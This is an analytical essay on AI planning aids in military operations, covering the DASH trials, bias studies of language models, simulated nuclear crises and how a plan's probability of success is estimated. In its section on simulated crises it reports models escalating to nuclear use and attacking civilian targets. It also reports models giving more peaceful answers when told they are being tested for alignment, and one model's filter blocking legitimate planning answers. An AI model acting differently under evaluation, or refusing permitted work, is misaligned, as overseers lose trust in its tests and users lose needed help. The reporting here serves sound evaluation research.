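The Air Force's DASH-2 experiment, in the summer of 2025, focused on choosing the best available weapon for a given target. Software developers watched crews of battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation, then built tools to help them. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the tools answered in under ten seconds, produced 30 times more options than crews without them, and were about as accurate as people. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem.

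Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the trials, was more cautious. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he says the machine produced ten plans in about eight seconds while humans produced three in 16 minutes, but adds that not all the machine's plans were viable. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gives the example of a plan that uses an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. An officer could easily miss that mistake because the rest of the plan looks right.

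Henley mentions one tool for which a single adjustment would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Out of 300 options, 90 would be invalid at the 70% rate and 30 at a 90% rate, and a staff would still have to find them.

At DASH-3, in September 2025, crews from the United States, Canada and Britain had to produce whole courses of action for planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base, investigating a strange electromagnetic signal and protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97% of the best tool's plans were "viable" and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the plans people made. The tools took less than a minute, while people took about 19 minutes.

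### What the 97% measures

Henley does not define "viable" or name the judges, whom Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* identifies only as the Air Force. The tools took account of risk, fuel, time limits, routes and force packaging (which aircraft and supporting units go together), so a viable plan presumably got those right. The simulation could not handle weather properly, so the organisers announced its effects themselves, such as the closure of an airfield. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the AI's plans "about 80% solutions". A plan might therefore be judged viable and still need work, although she may have been describing one of the weaker tools.

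Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, told Breaking Defense that the trial had deliberately put people at a disadvantage. They had an hour to solve problems outside their normal training, under pressure from the organisers. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of guidance and weapons data beforehand, but the crews forgot or misremembered much of it. The company behind the winning tool had cleaned up all the spreadsheets and converted the written guidance into a form its software could use. A real staff would also need someone to do that work, which the comparison of 19 minutes with one minute doesn't include.

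The 97% is also the score of the best of several tools, while the 48% describes people in general, and picking the top scorer inflates the result. If six equally good tools each had an 85% chance of producing a valid plan, and each produced thirty plans, luck would raise the top score to about 93% on average. But luck of that size can't explain a gap of 49 percentage points, so at least one tool did make fewer errors than these crews on these problems.

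The share of viable plans is still an odd measure of a staff, because a commander carries out only one plan. If a crew offers three options and each independently has a 48% chance of being viable, there is an 86% chance that at least one is. The crew's main problem may be recognising which one. A viable plan can also lose, and the Air Force has not reported testing the DASH-3 plans against an opponent who could react to them. Its call for proposals for the course-of-action sprint, posted on BidNet Direct, lists missed opportunities, speed, errors and the operator's confidence in the result as measures. A judge can assess all of these without playing out the battle.

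### The trials of 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force connected tools from different companies, so that one identified possible actions against a target, a second chose weapons and a third built the full course of action. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) quotes a captain whose team could do five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken a week earlier. The developers had improved the tools during that week, but the team had also had a week's practice. Ohlund told DefenseScoop (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026) that early trends again showed much faster decisions, but the data analysis was still under way and he gave no figure for viability.

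That figure matters more when tools depend on each other's output. If software got each of the 13 steps in the Air Force's planning framework right 97% of the time, and its errors were independent and nobody corrected them, only 67% of plans would be free of mistakes.

Another sprint, in July 2026, was closer to a real operation. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that organisers changed the rules of engagement, which govern when troops may use force, while the crews were working. Ohlund says the sprint also drew on game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others choose, and gave crews ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. These conditions test judgment much better, but the Air Force has not published a comparison of human and machine scores from the sprint.

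### Older systems and fairer judges

Long before language models, the US Army had software that could plan about as well as a staff. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) describes CADET, which the Army began funding in the 1990s. A commander gives it a sketch and a short statement of the plan, typically with 2 to 20 main tasks. CADET breaks these tasks into up to 500 smaller actions, assigns units and routes, estimates losses and supplies, and adds likely enemy reactions and the responses to them. This takes about 20 seconds on a laptop.

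CADET's designers considered game-theory methods that could have invented a strategy, but rejected them because the software had to follow the commander's own concept. They also doubted that officers would accept countermoves chosen by a process they could not understand. CADET therefore works within a plan that a person has already shaped, although it calculates in a way no staff would.

The test of CADET was small but better designed than the published DASH comparisons. Nine officers graded plans for five brigade attacks without knowing who or what had produced them. To hide the source, the researchers tidied some of the human plans to look computer-made and added spelling mistakes to some of CADET's. Before the grading, a retired officer had edited CADET's plans, changing no more than 3% of the entries. On a scale of 1 to 10, where 5 was typical Army quality, CADET's plans averaged 4.2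 and the human plans 4.4.

Kott and colleagues conclude that CADET matched the human staffs, but the grades varied so much that the test could have missed a full-point advantage for either. The human plans scored 3.9 in their original form and about 5 after the researchers tidied them without changing the content. That difference could also be due to chance, but it is larger than the difference between CADET and the staffs, and it is a good reason to give judges every plan in the same format.

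The saving in labour is clearer. CADET's plans took about 0.4 person-hours each, not counting the time needed to enter the commander's sketch, while the staffs' plans took an estimated 16. In a second experiment, a team of eight officers with CADET and other aids worked much faster than a team of eight without them and produced plans of similar quality. Each condition had only one team, so the results don't separate the effect of the software from the abilities of the officers.

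In DARPA's Deep Green programme, planned to start in 2008, people would invent options and software would work out where they might lead. AFCEA's *Deep Green Helps Warriors Plan Ahead* describes its three parts. Officers would sketch a plan on a screen, a simulator called Blitzkrieg would branch it into many possible futures, and Crystal Ball would use reports from the battle to update which futures were becoming likely. If a bad one was approaching, the system would warn the staff to prepare new options. A staff can't do this much branching by hand, since three options for each side make nine combinations and a second round of choices makes 81.

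DARPA wanted the first version of the system to analyse three options per side within 30 minutes, and the final version to do so within three minutes. The programme manager also planned to judge the system by whether its warnings came early enough to make a staff more effective than one working without it. That is a better standard than counting viable plans, but AFCEA's article predates the work, so it has no results.

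In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) tested an experimental system of the same name by playing out its plans in a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II. They gave a 2023 language model extracts from military manuals, a mission and the positions of all the units. The model had to get a force across a river and seize an objective, though the scoring could reward destroying enemy units over taking the bridge. The best version scored 3.4% below a human expert and lost more of its own units.

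The expert could redirect units throughout the battle, while COA-GPT gave each unit one order at the start, which may explain many of its losses. But some versions of COA-GPT received two rounds of human advice, including which units should attack the enemy's aircraft and artillery, and this improved their scores. The enemy defended fixed positions and flew a fixed patrol, so a plan could succeed without anticipating a change in the enemy's plans.

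### When nobody supplies the missing fact

Officers who rely on a machine's plan before thinking about the problem themselves can be slow to notice its flaws. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a war game at the US Army War College in July 2025 in which one team used Donovan, a Scale AI system, to produce a plan. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources, which the players noticed about thirty minutes into the game. Even then, one of them replied, "The machine said it was okay," and the team nearly lost because of the delay.

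In another exercise that month, students planned an American response to a Chinese cyberattack without considering Taiwan, and the AI didn't mention it either. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such systems can't reason about situations without precedent. One omission is weak evidence for such a broad claim, especially since the students made the same mistake. Wilcox and Metcalf themselves call their evidence anecdotal. The war game also used GPT-4o, which is well behind the models of late 2026.

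A larger test with newer models found that omissions are indeed their main weakness. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) gave twenty models ten invented crises, each described in ten to twelve documents, and asked for a mission analysis of each. Military planners had written 1,257 requirements for a good answer. The best model met 62% of them.

| What the requirement depended on | Share met, sixteen main models |
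|---|---|
| A fact stated in one document | 58% |
| Facts from several documents | 49% |
| A judgment stated nowhere | 33% |

About 60% of the failures were omissions. The models met 72% of the requirements when asked to list the limits on an operation, but only 31% when asked what the commander would still need to know before deciding. They also made three to five of the mistakes the planners had listed in advance, such as treating an uncertain report as confirmed. One model's content filter cut off every answer about one crisis and most of those about another, which is a serious fault in a planning aid.

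These scores can't show that a human staff would do better, because Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did not test one. Four planners who graded a sample of the answers agreed with each other only moderately, so even a very good staff would probably score well below 100%. The models also worked from a single prompt with a limit of 3,000 words, and a system that checked its own draft might find some of what was missing.

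### Intent, deception and political limits

The case for machines is good on routing, timing, fuel and force packaging. The best DASH-3 tool beat the crews on problems that consisted largely of these tasks, and CADET roughly matched experienced staffs with a fraction of the labour. Both tools had a clear mission and organised data to work from.

None of the trials tested whether a machine can decide what an operation is for. CADET's users drew the main plan, COA-GPT's prompt named the objective, and the briefing for DASH-3 included the commander's intent. If the commander wants the bridge mainly to reassure a nearby town, arriving quietly at night may be the wrong plan, even if it uses little fuel.

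Deception is hard to score without an enemy that can be deceived. In the bridge mission, the company could send nine vehicles by road and three noisily up the track to draw an ambush away. This would use 1,560 litres of fuel and leave 240, compared with 360 left if all twelve took the road, and the three decoys would arrive an hour after the rest. A judge who looked at time and fuel would mark the plan down. Whether it is better depends on whether the enemy falls for it, which cannot be tested with a viability check or against an enemy on a fixed patrol.

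MA-Bench included political limits. In one of its crises, American forces must protect civilians in Cuba while staff separately prepare for possible regime change. A good analysis has to recognise that the two efforts must stay apart, because any sign of planning for regime change would support the accusation that protecting civilians is a pretext for invasion. This requirement belongs to the group that models met only a third of the time, and there is no human score for comparison.

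An army could better test whether planning software helps by giving the same missions to equally experienced staffs, with and without the software, and having officers command the enemy. Some missions should be familiar and others new. Judges who do not know which staffs used the software would score whether each staff achieved its objective, such as holding a bridge, what losses it took, and whether it stayed within political limits.

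## Do language models share human biases?

Software can correct a staff's biases only if it does not share them. A formula that adds up ratings is not biased toward any plan, but a language model might be.

Because a language model learns from text that people wrote, it can pick up their errors. Developers then tune the model on people's ratings of its answers, and raters who enjoy having their views confirmed will reward it for confirming them. But tuning can also remove errors. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) cites one study in which the intuitive errors of early GPT models weakened or vanished in ChatGPT, and another in which tuning gave models new biases. Researchers therefore have to test a model for human biases, because knowing how it was made isn't enough to tell whether it has them.

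### Two versions of one question

Researchers test a model for a bias by giving it two versions of a problem that differ only in a detail that should not affect the answer. For the bridge mission, both versions could ask how fast the company will drive on the paved road, with possible answers from 20 to 70 km/h in steps of five. The second version adds that the road is called Route 70. The name has nothing to do with speed, so any shift towards 70 is anchoring.

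Kraishan turns the shift into a score:

score = k × (average answer with the change − average answer without it) / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of possible answers, numbered in order, and k is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means the model errs in the same direction as people. If the model's average answer moves from option 5 (40 km/h) to option 6.6 (48 km/h), the score is 1.6 / 10, or 0.16. A score of zero means the change had no effect.

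The added number has to be irrelevant, because moving towards 70 km/h would be sensible if an experienced driver had predicted it. To address this, *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) attributes the same number to a random generator in one version and to a reliable source in another.

A framing test works the same way. One version says that nine of the twelve vehicles will get through, and the other says that three will be lost. If the model recommends the attack in only one case, the wording made the difference.

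### Which biases shrink

*The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these assessments, covered 45 models and eight biases. Psychologists wrote 220 scenarios, and the researchers varied the details and collected more than 2.8 million answers. The share of biased answers ranged from 18% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57% for the smallest model in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The table compares that model with one about 140 times its size and with GPT-4.1.

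| Bias | Smallest Qwen2.5 | Largest Qwen2.5 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | 60% | 9% | 1% |
| Availability (judging likelihood by how easily examples come to mind) | 36% | 2% | 4% |
| Framing | 70% | 44% | 19% |
| Anchoring | 44% | 24% | 21% |
| Overattribution (blaming character rather than circumstances) | 54% | 33% | 11% |
| Representativeness (judging by resemblance to a type) | 57% | 60% | 47% |

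Increasing model size nearly eliminated two of these biases but did not reduce representativeness. However, some of the answers in the last row may not be mistakes. In one example, a model is told that one of two people is an electrician and the other a therapist, and that one is wearing overalls. Knipper and colleagues count it as biased to guess that the person in overalls is the electrician. But clothes are evidence about jobs, and an intelligence officer who ignored such evidence would do badly.

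More detailed prompts also had mixed effects. Between the least and most detailed prompts, the share of biased answers fell from 28% to 13% on availability but rose from 33% to 46% on overattribution. Overattribution includes blaming an opponent's actions on his character, which Kahneman and Renshon consider a hawkish error, so a longer briefing about an enemy commander may not reduce a model's bias against him.

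A newer model makes at least one classic error much less often than people do. The conjunction fallacy is judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone, such as thinking the enemy is more likely to "withdraw and blow up the bridge" than to "withdraw". *Multi-Estimate Elicitation* cites a study in which 18.8% of GPT-5's judgments contained this error, compared with 58.5% of people's.

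### Whether thinking longer helps

Knipper and colleagues found that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, showed less framing bias but no similar improvement on other biases. On framing, the reasoning model QwQ-32B gave biased answers 18% of the time, compared with 40% for an ordinary Qwen model of the same size. Psychologists often blame biases on fast, intuitive thinking, so one might have expected the extra steps to help with other biases too.

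Kraishan tested the idea more directly by comparing reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models, or with close relatives, and varying how much thinking he requested. Seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, answered 30 paired management problems covering six biases. The reasoning models were no less biased than the ordinary ones, and more thinking did not reliably reduce any model's bias. However, the range of thinking was narrow. Claude averaged at most about 620 tokens (pieces of words) per answer, and GPT-5.1 thought for the same short time however much he requested.

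Anchoring was the only bias that ran in the same direction as in humans. It appeared in all seven models, with an average score of 0.16. Framing scored −0.34, so wording that pushes people towards an option pushed the models away from it. Kraishan suspects that developers have trained models so hard to sound rational that the models overcorrect. If he is right, adjusting a model's answers for the human framing effect would make them worse.

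These results could easily depend on the choice of problems, since there were only five for each bias. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026), where models looked for security flaws in software, framing moved every model in the human direction, but anchoring moved GPT in the opposite direction. Anchoring also varies between different developers' models. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026), models counted the errors in a text after seeing a suggested number. An index of how strongly that number influenced the answer reached 1.07 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but never rose above 0.12 for Gemini 3.1. Because biases vary between models and tasks, an army has to test the model it plans to use on the task it plans to give it.

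### When the model looks for its own evidence

A planning aid often has to search for reports before it can answer, which gives bias more chances to affect the result. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested for bias during search in ten models, some released in 2026. They invented small worlds with known answers so the models could not rely on memory, and recorded what each model searched for, opened and concluded.

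The researchers changed one thing at a time. In some trials the search page listed a document supporting the wrong answer above one supporting the right answer, and in others the order was reversed. Some models started with a record of ten steps that had made no progress, and others with an equally long but neutral record. Some received a wrong suggestion from the user. The table shows how much harm each change did, in percentage points.

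| Model | Wrong document first: more wrong answers | Ten failed steps: fewer changes of approach | Wrong suggestion: fewer right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 26 | 15 | −2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15 | 8 | −2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 5 | 42 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 63.5 | 34 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66 | 0 | 21.5 |

A colonel's wrong hunch about the enemy would apparently do little harm if the planning aid used Opus 5, but a great deal if it used GPT-5.6 Sol. When its instructions included the hunch, GPT-5.6 Sol became much less likely to run searches that turned up the evidence against it.

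The models also went wrong at different points. When the wrong document came first, Opus 5 opened the right one in 58 of 200 trials and never gave the wrong answer in those trials. GPT-5.6 Sol opened the right document in 193 trials but still gave the wrong answer in 69% of them. Making the models read more would probably help Opus 5, but GPT-5.6 Sol needs a different remedy.

The failed steps resemble the sunk-cost effect, in which people stick with a losing course because of what they have already put into it. Feeling responsible for the original decision is thought to be part of the cause in people. Telling the models that the failed work was their own rather than somebody else's made no detectable difference, so their error probably has a different cause.

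When Xiao and Yu put the full text of every document in the prompt, the order stopped mattering for nine of the ten models. This was an easier task, and each document was only about 18 words long. Still, a battalion with a dozen short reports on the bridge would be better off pasting in all of them than letting the software choose which to open.

### Where models do worse than people

Some models have exaggerated a human error in the newsvendor problem, in which a seller orders stock before knowing the demand and throws away whatever is left. A logistics officer faces the same choice when sending fuel to a position where the troops will have to abandon any surplus.

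In *Large Language Newsvendor*, Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025) set the selling price at 12 and made every demand from 1 to 300 equally likely. If an item costs 3, an unsold one loses 3 and a missed sale loses 9. The best order is therefore 225, which has a 9/12, or 75%, chance of covering demand. If an item costs 9, the best order is 75, which has a 25% chance of covering demand. People order too close to the middle of the demand range in both cases.

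| | Cost 3 (best order 225) | Cost 9 (best order 75) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 177 | 134 |
| GPT-4 | 182 | 175 |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 169 |
| Llama, small version | 148 | 158 |

GPT-4 exaggerated the human error only for the expensive item. It ordered 100 too many, an error 70% larger than people's, but did slightly better than people with the cheap item.

The models overreacted to recent demand in both halves. After the rounds in which their orders missed demand by the most, people moved their next order towards the latest demand 17% to 38% of the time, depending on which item came first. GPT-4o did so 83% to 100% of the time. Demand was random, so the latest figure didn't help predict the next one. An aid that did this would keep sending extra fuel to whichever company ran short the day before. These are old models, and current ones may not order as badly, but the test is easy to repeat.

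### Models in simulated crises

Most tests of models on questions of war use simulations. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, run invented nations. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all five escalated at first and that most of them, on rare occasions, chose extreme violence or nuclear weapons. Developers have since replaced those models, but later experiments have followed a similar design.

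The best comparison with people is *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), in which 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, played American advisers in a crisis with China near Taiwan, and three GPT models simulated such teams. Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, compared with ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o, so the newer models were less like the experts. The newer models were more aggressive than the experts in some choices and less aggressive in others. All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let an AI weapon choose targets.

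The simulated advisers hardly disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Making all the players pacifists, or all of them aggressive sociopaths, had no significant effect on the results. A military staff would have learned very little about cautious or aggressive officers by using such a model to rehearse an argument between them.

Newer models have played much longer games. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude used nuclear weapons on the battlefield in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model ever chose any of the eight kinds of concession available.

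GPT-5.2's behavior changed most between games. In games without a deadline, it was restrained, expected its opponents to be restrained too, and lost to both rival models. With a deadline, it used nuclear weapons in every game and won 75% of its games against the same models. It reached all-out nuclear war twice, but only because the simulation randomly replaced some choices with more violent ones to represent accidents. Payne points out that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have caused part of the change. No people played the game, so we don't know how many concessions they would have made.

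*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by experts, with a single choice in each. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time, though the combined rate of nuclear threats and nuclear use ranged from 8% to 23% across models. Payne's models instead faced an opponent who kept escalating for up to forty turns, which probably explains much of the difference in results.

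Adding sentences about a threat to the nation's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the share of nuclear choices by up to 8.3 percentage points. A threat to survival is relevant to the decision, so this isn't purely a framing effect. Inconsistent answers to the same question are harder to justify. When Jensen and colleagues asked each escalation question five times, changing only the order of the options, all five answers agreed for just 43% of the questions.

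*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) examined the targets that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 chose in 90 simulated air wars, with each model playing all six nations in its own simulations. Gemini attacked at least one purely civilian target, such as a hospital or refugee camp, in 17% of its simulations, and Llama did so in 67%. The expected civilian deaths per strike on a civilian or dual-use target also rose, from 16.5 early in the simulations to 27.7 late on. Each simulation allowed up to 252 actions, so attacks on purely civilian targets were a small share of what the models did. But the law of war forbids such attacks, so military staff using these models would have to catch every one. Drinkall does not claim that his results predict how systems adapted for military use would behave.

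### From a simulated crisis to a real one

A model may answer differently when told it is being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 current models to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they would be to start a war. He varied the chance of success, public support, civilian and military deaths, and economic cost. In half of the 12,800 trials, he added one sentence: "You are tested for alignment with human values."

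The sentence cut the average answer from 20.7 to 7.3, and all 20 models gave lower answers with it. Civilian deaths became the most important factor in the answers of 12 models, whereas the chance of success had been the most important for 17 models without the sentence. On average, the models gave less weight to success and public support, but not clearly more to civilian deaths.

Safety tests may therefore make models look more peaceful than they will be in a headquarters. They could also make models look more aggressive, because a model that recognises a war game may take risks it would advise a real commander against. The language of the prompt can also matter. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) proposes asking in Japanese, which makes some models much less likely to recommend a nuclear strike.

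A simulation also tests the model in the wrong role. Payne's models led countries, whereas a planning aid answers narrower questions from officers who can reject its advice. Simulations are good at showing that a model's answers change for bad reasons, which is enough to rule it out for some work. They can't show how often bad advice would reach a real commander, or how often the commander would take it. An army could estimate both better by putting the same questions to the aid and to experienced officers during ordinary exercises, without labelling the questions as a test.

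### Removing a bias or hiding it

The easiest remedy is to give the model an instruction. Kraishan told models to repeat every number in the question before answering, and the anchoring score fell by 0.015, or about a tenth, which could be due to chance. Xiao and Yu found that instructions could get models to open more of the opposing evidence while their answers became less accurate. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation* did not find that asking for several estimates works in every case.

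Chupilkin's result shows how an instruction can hide a model's tendency. The answers looked more humane with the instruction in the prompt, but the old ones came back when it was removed. A staff could keep such an instruction in every prompt, but it would need to check more than the average answer. That average could change because the aid gives less weight to whether the attack will work, even if the commander wanted it to give more weight to civilian lives.

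Training changes the model itself, so its effects do not depend on anyone remembering the right sentence. But a developer who trains a model on well-known bias tests may only teach it to recognise those tests. The "Route 70" bridge question would be a better check than a famous puzzle, provided nobody had used it in training. The test should also count errors in both directions, since a model that has overcorrected would pass a test that counts only humanlike mistakes.

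Where a formula exists, the most promising remedy is to have a separate program do the arithmetic. When Liu and colleagues gave their models the formula for the best order and changed the range of demand to between 901 and 1,200, GPT-4o came within about one unit of the best order. GPT-4's error fell from 43 units to 13 for the cheap item and from 100 to five for the expensive one. Liu and colleagues stress that some bias remained, but most of it was gone, although the new range of demand may have helped. GPT-4 sometimes worked out the right answer and then adjusted it, so the program should send its number straight to the officer, not back through the model.

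The program can still give a wrong answer if it receives wrong figures. Suppose a language model reads the reports, and an irrelevant number raises its estimate of the company's speed from 40 km/h to 45. Given that estimate, the program will correctly divide 120 km by 45 km/h and report that the company will reach the bridge at 04:40 instead of 05:00. Checking the arithmetic would not reveal the error, so the staff would have to check the speed against records of past marches.

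## How a probability of success is calculated and checked

March speed is only one of the estimates a staff needs before it can tell a commander how likely a plan is to work. Software can combine the estimates into a single figure, such as a 70% chance of success. But the company will go to the bridge only once, and one success or failure can't show whether the 70% was right.

### What 70% means for a plan carried out once

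A 70% probability of success may mean that 70% of a group of similar operations succeeded, or that the plan worked in 700 of 1,000 runs of a computer model. It may also mean how strongly somebody believes in the plan, in which case that person should think it fair to risk $70 to win $30 on the plan's success. The same plan can get a different figure under each meaning, so a commander should ask which meaning the staff intends.

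A single result can't show whether 70% was right, since a plan with that chance fails three times in ten. Friedman, Baker and colleagues, in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, point out that when a candidate given a 70% chance loses an election, it is hard to tell poor judgment from bad luck. Checking requires many forecasts, and even 20 leave considerable doubt. If a staff gave 20 plans a 70% chance each, they would expect 14 to succeed. If the true chance were only 50%, there would still be about a 1 in 17 chance of at least 14 successes.

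No battalion fights often enough to build such a record quickly. But each plan contains many smaller forecasts, such as when a company will pass a crossroads and how much fuel it will have on arrival. An army can check dozens of these in one exercise.

### Records, simulations and judgment

A planner can start with past operations. If the battalion arrived on time in 14 of its last 20 night marches, its success rate was 70%, although with so few marches the underlying rate could easily be anywhere from about 50% to 85%. The estimate also depends on which marches count as similar. If only five of them crossed ground that an enemy was watching, and the battalion arrived on time in two of those, the estimate is 40%. Those five marches resemble the mission more closely, but they are a very small sample.

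Records also leave out the operations that commanders called off. If commanders cancelled the attacks that looked hopeless, the success rate of the rest will overstate the chance that a plan nobody has screened yet will work.

A simulation can supply cases the army never recorded. *Game Theory and Prescriptive Analytics for Naval Wargaming Battle Management Aids* (Johnson, Miller and colleagues, 2022) proposes software for the US Navy that would simulate each course of action and its knock-on effects to predict whether it would succeed. The software is a concept and has not been tested. Running a simulation more times reduces the error due to chance, which is usually no more than two or three percentage points with 1,000 runs. It does not correct errors in the model itself, such as leaving out mines.

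The remaining method is to ask a person or a language model to estimate the probability. They can consider information that no record or simulation covers, such as a prisoner's claim that half the enemy company has gone home. But this method also makes it easiest to produce a figure without any basis, so it helps to start from the record of similar cases and explain each adjustment.

### Four phases and one assumption

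Suppose the company must pass a crossroads, reach the bridge, clear it of enemy soldiers and hold it until noon. The staff gives each phase, taken on its own, a 90% chance. If the phases are independent, the chance that all four work is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.66

A commander who sees four slides marked 90% may not expect a one-in-three chance of failure. But the phases probably aren't independent. Say that all of them depend on the enemy not knowing that the company is coming, which the staff thinks is 80% likely. If the enemy doesn't know, each phase has a 97% chance of working. If the enemy does know, each has a 62% chance. Each phase is still 90% overall, because 0.8 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 0.62 = 0.90. The chance for the whole plan is now

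0.8 × 0.97⁴ + 0.2 × 0.62⁴ = 0.708 + 0.030 = 0.74

The plan is more likely to succeed than before because its phases tend to fail together. If the enemy knows about the plan, several phases are likely to fail in the same attempt, but that counts as only one failure of the plan.

Another way to get the same answer is to multiply together each phase's chance of success given that the earlier phases worked, which are 90%, 92%, 94% and 95%. They rise because each success is evidence that the enemy doesn't know. A simulation should set whether the enemy knows once per run and use that value in all four phases. If it sets the value afresh in each phase, it will wrongly give 66%.

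Shared assumptions also make backups less useful. Sending a second company with the same 74% chance of success raises the battalion's chance of at least one success to 93% if the two outcomes are independent, but only to 84% if both depend on the enemy not knowing.

This result depends on the 80% figure, which may be little more than an intelligence officer's hunch. Varying only that figure changes the plan's chance of success as follows.

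| Chance that the enemy doesn't know | Chance that the plan succeeds |
|---|---|
| 90% | 81% |
| 80% | 74% |
| 70% | 66% |
| 50% | 52% |

Each ten points of error in the assumption changes the result by about seven points. Checking the phases separately would not reveal a mistake about how they depend on each other, because each phase works 90% of the time in both versions of the original example. The staff also needs to record whether phases tend to fail together.

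### When the chance is good enough

Whether 74% is enough depends on what the commander stands to gain and lose. Let B be the benefit of success and C the cost of failure, both compared with not acting, and let p be the probability of success. Acting is worthwhile on average when

p × B > (1 − p) × C

which rearranges to

p > C / (C + B)

If failure at the bridge would do twice as much harm as success would do good, the threshold is 2 / (2 + 1), or 67%. The plan passes at 74%. It would have fallen short if the staff had wrongly multiplied the probabilities of the four phases as though the phases were independent. It would also fall just short if the chance that the enemy doesn't know were 70% instead of 80%, so the staff's remaining time is probably best spent finding out more about what the enemy knows.

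Software can do this arithmetic, but the commander has to supply B and C, since they include what the bridge is worth and how many casualties are acceptable. When choosing among several plans, the commander should compare their average results as well as check each plan against the threshold, and should consider whether waiting an hour for a scout's report would be better than any of them.

The rule fails if nobody has defined success. If the company arrives by 06:00 in 830 of 1,000 simulated runs but still holds the bridge at noon in only 600, the probability of success could be 83% or 60%, and the threshold of 67% lies between them. The staff may also assign a value to one version of success while the software estimates the probability of the other. A usable definition specifies the result, the place and the deadline, so that officers who disagree about the plan would still agree afterwards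 on whether it had worked.

Describing the probability in vague words does similar damage. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put its chance of success at about 30%. Friedman and colleagues recount that, in their written report to President Kennedy, the chiefs described this as "a fair chance of success", which Kennedy took to mean that the odds were good. At 30%, the invasion made sense only if the benefit of success was more than about two and a third times the harm of failure, but Kennedy had no figure to use in that comparison.

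### Whether exact numbers carry information

Many officials avoid numbers because they think a figure such as 70% implies more precision than anyone has. Friedman and colleagues tested this belief with 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament that American intelligence sponsored. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 volunteers gave numerical probabilities on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb by a certain date. The researchers then rounded the forecasts to imitate vaguer language and measured how much worse the Brier scores became. To imitate "low", "moderate" and "high confidence", for example, they rounded to three levels, which changed every forecast above 67% to 83%.

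Some of the volunteers were "superforecasters", the top 2% of each year's participants. The table shows the average increase in error.

| Forecasts rounded to | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 31% | 562% |
| Three levels | 12% | 236% |
| Seven equal levels | 1.9% | 40% |
| Seven levels in the 2015 US intelligence guidelines | 0.7% | 6.1% |

The figures for superforecasters are very large partly because their errors were small to begin with. If a superforecaster gives a 98% chance to something that then happens, the squared error is 0.0004. Rounding to two levels turns the 98% into 75%, which raises the squared error to 0.0625.

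For most people, nearly all the benefit of finer estimates comes from using more than two or three levels of probability. Exact percentages add little to a good set of seven phrases, and rounding ordinary forecasters' most extreme estimates typically made them slightly more accurate, as one would expect if the forecasters were overconfident. But the test favors phrases because it assumes that the reader knows what range each one covers, which Kennedy evidently didn't.

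Making fine distinctions between probabilities also seems fairly easy to teach. Volunteers randomly assigned an hour of training in probability could usefully make finer distinctions than those without it, while education and skill with numbers made almost no difference once forecasting accuracy was taken into account. But the study can't show how well officers would judge their own plans, because the volunteers had no stake in the events and forecast only 76 days ahead on average.

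### AI forecasters in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions about real events. Early in 2026, the institute reported in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that the humans were ahead by 0.017 Brier points, and projected that AI would catch up in November. In July, earlier than projected, it announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, Cassi's, searches for current information and combines the forecasts of several models.

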